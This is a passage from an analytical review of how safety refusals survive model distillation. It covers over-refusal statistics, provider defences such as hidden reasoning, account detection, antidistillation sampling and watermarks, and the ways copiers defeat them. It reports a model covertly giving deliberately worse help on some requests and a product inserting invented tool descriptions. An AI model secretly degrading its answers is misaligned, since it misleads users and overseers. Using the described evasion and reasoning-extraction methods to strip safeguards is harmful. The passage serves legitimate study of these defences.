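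More examples of the same kind didn't help much. *R1-ACT* (2025) compared SafeChain's full set of 40,000 examples with a subset of 1,000 on the 14-billion-parameter student. The average harmful-answer rate was 60.7% with the full set and 62.9% with the subset.

The reasoning in the training examples seems to matter. When *ThinkSafe* removed the traces from the refusals but kept them in the answers to harmless requests, the 7-billion-parameter student's combined score was 44.4%, about the same as with no safety training, compared with 29.5% when the refusals included traces. The student may have struggled to learn to reason about harmless requests but not harmful ones. The pattern didn't hold for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, which became slightly safer without the traces.

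Zhang and colleagues retrained DeepSeek's models on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety questions with ordinary reasoning. The six students' average rejection rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9% and their responsibility rate from 50.7% to 65.9%. Coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The researchers claim an 18.39-point rise in rejections across all seven models, but the averages in their paper give a rise of 8.39 points. They report no test on harmless questions, so over-refusal could account for part of the gain.

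### Disagreement over the cost

Published figures for over-refusal after safety training differ widely. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter student and safety-trained versions of it on harmless XSTest prompts. The original refused 1.6%, the STAR-1 version 36.4% and the SafePath version 41.2%. *ThinkSafe* reports 2.4% for STAR-1 and 0% for SafePath on the same student.

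Two other papers help to judge between them. *STAR-S* (2026) tested the 14-billion-parameter student before and after STAR-1 training. *R1-ACT* gives the percentage of harmless prompts that students complied with, which is subtracted from 100 in the table below to give the refusal rate.

| Source | Student | Over-refusal before | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R1-ACT* | 1.5B | 1.2% | 66.0% |
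| *R1-ACT* | 7B | – | 33.2% |
| *R1-ACT* | 8B | – | 22.0% |
| *R1-ACT* | 14B | – | 12.0% |
| *STAR-S* | 14B | 10.4% | 14.4% |
| Fu and colleagues | 7B | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| *ThinkSafe* | 1.5B | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| *ThinkSafe* | 7B | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| *ThinkSafe* | 8B | 0.4% | 12.0% |

For the 7-billion-parameter student, *R1-ACT* agrees closely with Fu and colleagues. The low *ThinkSafe* figure probably reflects training that had little effect. In *ThinkSafe*, STAR-1 left the student's average harmful-answer rate at 50%, whereas *R1-ACT* measured 11% on its three safety tests. SafePath also changed almost nothing in *ThinkSafe*, but in Fu and colleagues' test it raised the share of openly stated harmful requests that the student didn't fulfil from 72% to 100%. *ThinkSafe* used LoRA on only some of the weight matrices, and the other studies may have used training that changed the student more.

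The papers also disagree partly because they judge refusals differently. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter student fully refused 18.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students 4.8%. *ThinkSafe* found no refusals in the smallest student. An over-refusal rate from one paper therefore can't be used as the baseline for another.

*R1-ACT* suggests that smaller students refuse more harmless requests than larger ones do, plausibly because they are less able to tell a harmful request from a harmless one that uses the same words, and so learn a cruder rule. Results from a large student are not a reliable guide to how a small one will behave.

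### Skills in permitted answers

Even if a teacher model refuses every harmful request, someone copying it can ask thousands of harmless programming questions and train a student model on the answers. The student can learn from them how to find faults in software, which takes much the same skill whether the user wants to repair a fault or exploit it. The teacher's refusals don't affect how the student uses what it learned from those answers.

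A more skilled student can do more harm even if it refuses just as often. If a student complies with 60% of harmful requests about hacking and 10% of those answers would work, it gives usable help on 6% of the requests. If distillation raises the share of answers that would work to 50%, it gives usable help on 30%, with the same refusal rate. In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues estimated that training on a safeguarded model's permitted answers could close about 40% of the capability gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

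OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, makes the same argument about the company's own products. OpenAI helps customers with coding and defensive security, and it warns that a model trained on many of those harmless outputs may learn skills that also apply to attacks. Biology raises a similar concern, since knowledge used in legitimate research could also help someone develop a pathogen.

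### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces from users and shows them summaries. To find out how much hiding the traces keeps from someone copying a model, the company ran an internal study of cyber skills. Every training run started from the same pretrained student and used one teacher's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One version of the student learned from the final answers, summaries and tool interactions that users normally see, and the other also learned from the teacher's exact traces.

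The student with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests after supervised fine-tuning, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the study. After OpenAI trained both students further with reinforcement learning, the one with exact traces was ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested for answering. With less, the student trained on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes this result more favourably for exact traces, as an advantage that persisted at higher computing budgets.

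OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result after fine-tuning supports this, but the later result supports it only for copiers who can let the model think for a long time, which serious attackers may well be able to do. For everyone else, the summaries and answers that OpenAI already shows were the better training material. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, also warn that results measured right after distillation can change with further reinforcement learning.

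The length of the traces could explain why the ranking depended on computing power. A student that learns from full traces probably writes long ones itself, and may use up a small budget before it reaches an answer. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) provide some independent support. They took about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teachers and had other models compress them to 9–21% of their length. Students trained on the short versions wrote outputs 3 to 19 times shorter, but those trained on the full traces were more accurate at every size tested. The study covered general reasoning, not cyber skills, and compared full traces with compressed ones rather than with the summaries a company shows its users.

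OpenAI's comparison measures what the traces add. Both students learned from the teacher's visible work, so the gap between them excludes any skill that passed through that work alone. That skill matters more to a company deciding whether its refusals are enough protection. To measure it, OpenAI would need to compare the summary student with the same pretrained model given equal training on material from another source, similar to the human-answers control described earlier.

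The comparison also tested skills rather than refusals, so it doesn't show how hiding traces affects refusals. The *ThinkSafe* results suggest that a student learns to refuse better when it sees the reasoning behind a refusal, so hiding traces could make a copy somewhat less safe as well as somewhat less skilled. If the copier sends only harmless prompts, hiding traces would make little difference to the copy's safety, because few of the traces would discuss a refusal.

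### Tests of models that may be copies

When a company accuses a rival of distillation, a weak safety score for the rival's model can seem to confirm the accusation. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek copied one of its models to build R1, and R1 has done very badly on at least one outside safety test. Zhang and colleagues report that when Robust Intelligence, a subsidiary of Cisco, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench on R1, all 50 attacks succeeded.

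This doesn't show that distillation caused the weakness. R1's training included DeepSeek's own safety stage, which may have been inadequate. Training for reasoning may also have contributed, since *ThinkSafe* cites research that found safer models tend to reason less well. The choice of test also makes a large difference. By the subtraction above, the same R1 refused about two-thirds of the risky questions in CHiSafetyBench.

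Government testers face the same limit. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, can measure how often a released model refuses, which helps anyone deciding whether to deploy it. But to attribute a weakness to distillation, a tester would need a second version of the model, trained the same way except for the suspect data, and only the developer could make one. An outsider usually doesn't know how much of the training data came from another company's model, or whether any of it contained refusals. Even with DeepSeek's six openly distilled students, it's unclear which starting models to compare them with.

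A good score would not be conclusive either, because a developer could copy a rival's skills and then add its own safety training. The finished model might then refuse more reliably than the rival's model.

The accusations remain contested. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people associated with Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, were at the core of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that Moonshot had denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to judge either way. Trying to extract traces also doesn't mean successfully training on them, and OpenAI said the requests it logged were "not necessarily successful".

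Comparing the text of traces gives more direct evidence of copying than safety scores do. Researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions gave several open models 90 questions, along with the first few words of traces captured from closed models. Kimi K3 often continued much as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. A DeepSeek model and Thinking Machines' Inkling didn't show this similarity to Claude. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Similar traces might also come from shared public data, which now includes much text written by other companies' models.

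## What a provider can do: limit, detect, alter or trace the copying

A provider can restrict what its interface returns, search its traffic for copiers, alter its answers so that a student model learns less from them, or mark its answers to recognise copies later. Tests of these defences mostly measure how much skill the student gains. These results are weak evidence about refusals, because a defence can make a student worse at maths without making it more likely to refuse to help with a crime.

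### Restricting what the interface offers

Many providers used to return token probabilities along with the text, but have since restricted them because they help copiers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes other restrictions. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, for example, Anthropic no longer lets customers write the opening words of the model's answer, a feature DeepSeek still offers. Such changes also make work harder for honest developers, who use probabilities to estimate a model's confidence and fixed openings to keep answers in a set format.

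Hiding probabilities protects some models much more than others. It greatly slowed the copying of Tramèr and colleagues' classifiers, but barely reduced the accuracy of Krishna and colleagues' copy of a sentiment model. It also does not reliably make a copy more likely to refuse.

Providers also check who their customers are. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it says copiers exploited most. The extra checks fall mainly on students, researchers and small companies.

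A stricter option is to block a whole subject. Anthropic stops Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, and Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that this foiled a rival developer's attempt to improve its own model's cyber skills. The student can't train on answers the teacher never gives, but it can still learn some of the same skills from ordinary programming answers. Blocking also denies access to honest security staff. And the student wouldn't learn to refuse cyber requests unless the copier kept the blocked responses and trained on them.

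### The campaigns that companies report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said it traced them through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases through other companies that had seen the same actors. The post doesn't include those records, so readers can't check the attribution.

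OpenAI logged 16,000 suspicious requests over two days in July 2026, during a campaign targeting hidden reasoning that it linked to people associated with Moonshot. Investigators then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to a single operation.

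The next table sets these claims beside one from Anthropic's September report, as described by Tom's Hardware. The last column divides requests by accounts.

| Company and period | Accused | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, ten days | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
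| OpenAI, 24–25 July 2026 | Partly people linked to Moonshot | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | Under 4 |

A cap on each account's requests would hardly have affected the July campaign. Providers therefore look for signs of coordination, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. Copiers can make those signs harder to detect. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

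Javaheri and colleagues judge from public reports that this kind of detection mostly works after the fact. But Anthropic claims it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The accused companies have published few replies. Moonshot's denial about Kimi K3 came in July, before the September reports. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek's researchers rebutted earlier allegations about R1 in a 2025 *Nature* paper, but the accusations later resurfaced. Three US agencies, including the FBI, accuse Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" in the title of a September 2026 advisory that Javaheri and colleagues cite. The advisory gives the claims official backing, but the agencies may have relied partly on the accusing companies' evidence.

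What a student model learns about refusing depends partly on what the copiers collected. Most of the activity in the February post targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which would produce few refusals to learn from. But Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to teach its models evasions that DeepSeek had chosen. In the September claim, Moonshot was allegedly passing its customers' requests on to Claude. Claude presumably refused some of them, so a student trained on the answers would have seen refusals.

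Anthropic nevertheless wrote in February that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards. It offered no test of this.

### False alarms in a large stream of requests

On 12 October, Anthropic said its safety system's false-positive rate was less than 0.1%, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The report doesn't state whether this is a share of requests or of accounts.

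Suppose it means requests, and a provider receives 100 million a day, of which 10,000 are extraction attempts. If the system catches 99% of the attempts, it flags 9,900 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it also flags about 100,000 honest requests, so only 9% of its flags are correct. In general, if π is the share of requests that are extraction attempts, c the share of attempts caught and f the false-positive rate,

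share of flags that are correct = πc / [πc + (1 − π)f].

If c is close to 1 and extraction attempts are as common as false positives, about half the flags are wrong. In this example, that would mean about 100,000 attempts a day. If attempts made up 1% of traffic instead of 0.01%, 91% of the flags would be correct. So a low false-positive rate doesn't show that most of the people a provider stops are copiers.

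Several flags on an account distinguish a copier from an honest user better than one flag does. An honest account that sends 56 requests, the average in Anthropic's ten-day example, has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. If errors are independent, its chance of three or more is about 3 in 100,000, while a copier would trigger dozens. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a maths tutor who always asks for detailed working might trigger the same detector every day.

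The harm from wrongly flagging a request also depends on how the provider then handles it. Claude Fable 5 originally gave deliberately less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 30,000 requests a day in the example above. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and began sending flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and telling the user each time.

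Those limits targeted people building rival models rather than distillation itself, but a provider trying to detect copying faces the same choice between visible and hidden safeguards. In a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them. Hidden safeguards can be narrower and cause very few false positives, but honest users who get worse answers don't know to complain.

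### Protecting hidden reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users only summaries of their models' reasoning. In the October announcement, Anthropic said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also said the Chinese company Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

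Anthropic measured the fall itself, and it can count only the extraction it recognises. The number would drop if distillers gave up, but also if they switched to a method the detectors missed. The fall is also expressed as a ratio, which doesn't show how much reasoning distillers still extract.

OpenAI tested its protections internally, using automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. The success rates are averages over six attacker models.

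| Reasoning targeted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270 times |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 25 times |

An attacker would choose the easier target. Before the update that was an earlier request, with a success rate of 54.0%, and afterwards it was the current request, at 0.9%. The attacker's best success rate therefore fell by a factor of 60, much less than the factor of 270 implied by the headline figures. A copier making a million attempts would get 9,000 traces instead of 540,000, assuming the provider didn't ban the accounts first.

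The averages may also hide a stronger attacker. If all six models made the same number of attempts, an average of 0.2% could mean that one succeeded 1.2% of the time and the others never did. Because the comparison changed both the model and the safeguards, it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

OpenAI says it trains the model to decline to reveal its reasoning while still explaining its answers, and uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs, including data the model sends to other software. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the interface limits the reuse of reasoning across conversations, models and organisations. OKDIARIO reports that if a user edits an earlier message, the system also discards the reasoning that followed it. Developers whose software rewrites conversation histories may therefore have to pay for the model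 to reason again. OpenAI's success rates cover only attacks, so they don't show how often the safeguards obstruct honest users.

Even hiding the teacher's reasoning completely might protect less than these figures suggest, because the summaries users see are useful training material. Javaheri and colleagues used a small open model to expand summaries and final answers into approximate reasoning, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on the result. Right after distillation, this student did worse than one trained on the teacher's full reasoning traces. After both students had further reinforcement learning on maths problems, the gap almost disappeared on the two harder maths tests.

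The researchers found a similar result with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, for which they also had full traces to compare. This fits OpenAI's trace study, in which exact traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning only at the largest computing budget. But Javaheri and colleagues tested only small students on maths, and full traces could matter more to a large student learning long programming tasks. Hiding traces has other benefits, such as keeping a model from exposing passwords it has memorised.

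Protecting reasoning doesn't preserve refusals, and the *ThinkSafe* results suggest that it may even weaken them slightly.

### Answers altered to teach badly

Some defences leave the answers visible but make them poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes choosing tokens that are still likely under the teacher model, but favouring those that would harm a student model trained on them.

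The provider doesn't have the copier's student, so it estimates the harm with a proxy, a model of its own that stands in for the student. Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on a task the provider wants to protect, such as maths. Training the proxy on a token v, after the preceding text c, moves its weights along ∇log p_P(v | c). To a first approximation, this changes ℓ in proportion to

Δ(v) = ∇ℓ · ∇log p_P(v | c).

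If Δ(v) is positive, learning that token would make the proxy worse at maths. The teacher then chooses v with probability proportional to

exp[log p_T(v | c)/τ + λΔ(v)],

where p_T is the teacher's usual probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at zero, this is ordinary sampling.

Computing a separate gradient for every possible token would be slow. The method instead moves the proxy's weights θ_P a small distance ε along ∇ℓ and compares the probabilities before and after:

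Δ(v) ≈ [log p(v | c; θ_P + ε∇ℓ) − log p(v | c; θ_P)] / ε.

Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, with τ at 1. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, their new probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually outputs the token that was originally less likely. If the second token is a synonym of the first, the change matters little, but if it is the wrong number in a calculation, the honest user gets a wrong answer.

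Libon and colleagues report that, where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K, a 20% fall in its accuracy came with a fall of about 40% in the student's. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss for the teacher would probably be too much for a commercial service.

Other methods fine-tune the teacher to write answers that are harder to learn from, an approach called defensive output generation, or rewrite its reasoning traces before the user sees them. Libon and colleagues found a weakness in published tests of these methods, which assume that the copier asks each question once and trains on every answer without correcting any. DistillGuard, a 2026 benchmark for comparing defences (and a different project from Jahan and Sun's DistillGuard++), has the same weakness, so its rankings may not hold against a copier who responds to the defence.

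At least one altered-output defence seems to have been used in a commercial product. Leaked source code cited by Libon and colleagues showed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, added invented tool descriptions to some sessions. In those sessions, an honest user's model has false information in its instructions, although the leak doesn't show whether this made its work worse.

### Copiers who respond to the defence

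Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling against copiers who made modest efforts to evade it. They kept the original set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the student and 5,231 GSM8K problems. They measured the student's maths accuracy at five strengths of the defence.

The simplest response was to delete the repeated passages that the altered answers often contained, then train the student on what remained. This needed no extra queries and raised the student's accuracy well above the level in the original tests. At the stronger settings, training on the uncleaned answers had left the student worse than no distillation, but after cleaning, distillation improved the student at every strength tested.

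The researchers then let the copier ask again when an answer was wrong. At the three weakest settings of the defence, a copier that sent twice as many queries as there were problems could train a student almost as accurate as one trained on unaltered answers. They also tested an interface that let the copier supply the first word of each answer, which raised accuracy by about another 5 percentage points. With enough queries, this almost cancelled the defence at all five settings.

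Honest users would have to repeat their questions too. If a weakened teacher is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts on average to get a correct answer. For 5,231 problems, that is roughly 7,500 queries. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test should allow the copier at least as many queries as such a user. At the stronger settings they tested, a copier with this allowance recovered nearly all of the student's lost accuracy. If the provider responded by limiting repeated questions, it would also restrict honest users who repeat them because its defence made the answers less accurate.

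Javaheri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained small Qwen students on answers altered at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. They then gave the students reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers the model finds itself. At the two lower strengths, this nearly closed the gap with a student trained on ordinary answers, and both students did better than one given reinforcement learning without distillation. At the highest strength the damage lasted, but few customers would use a teacher that had lost 86% of its accuracy.

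The probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts helps explain the recovery. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Raising p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.1% to 2% makes little difference to one attempt, but over 100 attempts it raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 87%. Distillation can teach a student to find occasional solutions, and reinforcement learning can then make them common, so a test done right after distillation measures only the small initial improvement.

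None of these experiments measured refusals. Training on altered answers that damage the student's maths could leave its refusals unchanged, weaken them further or strengthen them, depending on how the changes to its weights interact. The later reinforcement learning could also affect refusals, because rewarding correct maths does not reinforce declining harmful requests.

### Marks and habits that identify a copy

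A watermark is a statistical pattern in the teacher's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens at each position, and the teacher slightly prefers the favoured ones. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up the preference. To check, the provider collects n tokens from the suspected copy, counts the number g that were favoured, and calculates

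z = (g − γn) / √[nγ(1 − γ)],

where γ is the share that would be favoured by chance.

If γ is one half and the student picks favoured tokens 52% of the time, 10,000 tokens will contain about 5,200 favoured ones instead of 5,000, so z is 4. If tokens are independent, an unmarked model would score that high about once in 32,000 tests. A very faint mark is therefore detectable, provided it survives training. But the amount of text needed grows with the inverse square of the excess over chance. If the copier dilutes the student's preference from 2 percentage points above chance to half a point, the provider needs 160,000 tokens for the same score.

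Rephrasing the answers before training is an obvious way to dilute a watermark. Javaheri and colleagues warn that subtle patterns in text often break when someone rephrases it, citing research on watermarks. In their own experiments with summaries, a second model wrote the reasoning that the student learned from. A copier who did this to improve the training data could erase a watermark unintentionally.

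The watermark also slightly changes the teacher's word choice for honest users. This is probably harmless in an essay, but code often has only one correct next token, so a provider has to weaken the watermark there or risk errors. A weaker watermark leaves less of a trace in coding answers, which copiers seem to want most.

Behavioural fingerprints use habits the teacher already has, so they don't affect honest users. One example is the comparison of reasoning traces that linked Kimi K3 to closed models. Refusals could be another, since a student may copy the teacher's wording. Li and colleagues' Llama student usually opened with an apology after training on Claude's refusals. However, that habit would be easy to remove, and other models share it. A student trained only on harmless answers might not acquire it, so a refusal fingerprint would tend to miss the copies that inherited the fewest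 refusals.

The set of requests a model refuses is harder to disguise than its wording, but comparing these sets to detect copying can easily produce false accusations. Suppose a provider's model and a suspected copy each refuse 60% of 200 borderline prompts. If their decisions were unrelated, they would agree on 52% of the prompts, and agreement of 75% would be more than six standard errors higher. But independent models also tend to refuse the most blatant requests and answer the mildest. If ten models known to be independent agreed with the provider's model on 65% to 78% of the prompts, then 75% would be unremarkable. The provider therefore has to estimate the test's error rate from independent models, because assuming unrelated decisions badly understates it.

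Tracing can support a ban, a lawsuit or a public accusation. It comes after the copier has trained the student model, so it doesn't remove the copied skills or add refusals.

### Making refusals travel with the skills

A provider controls its answers but not the copier's prompts or choice of training data, so a copier can avoid or delete every refusal. If the provider has authorised the copying, it can add refusals to the training set, which worked for Bianchi and colleagues' student models trained from base models.

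For unauthorised copying, the refusals would have to travel through harmless answers. The formula for antidistillation sampling suggests one way to attempt this. Instead of favouring tokens that make the proxy worse at maths, the teacher could favour those that make it more likely to give a refusal r to a harmful prompt x′. It would choose each token with probability proportional to

exp[log p_T(v | c)/τ + λ∇log p_P(r | x′) · ∇log p_P(v | c)].

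Tiny gains from many harmless answers could then add up, just as tiny losses can.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work reliably. The gradients come from the proxy, and a student with different starting weights might respond differently, as seems to happen in subliminal learning. Cleaning and rewriting the answers could remove the effect, as they weaken other alterations. Refusals that did transfer might not last, since training on harmless maths weakened the safety that Shang and colleagues' student models had learned from their teacher.

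A fair test would involve training student models from several families on either altered or ordinary answers to the same harmless prompts, then measuring their refusals and over-refusals right after distillation and again after reinforcement learning. It would also have to check that the altered answers were as useful to honest customers as the ordinary ones.

If Anthropic's allegation against Z.ai is right, GLM-5.3 is a copy that has both skills and refusals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the released model refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. In one benchmark for attacking Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos. The refusals could still have come from Z.ai's own safety training rather than from Claude. Users can also download GLM-5.3's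 weights for free and alter them. The model's refusal rate fell to 6% when Anthropic removed its safeguards.
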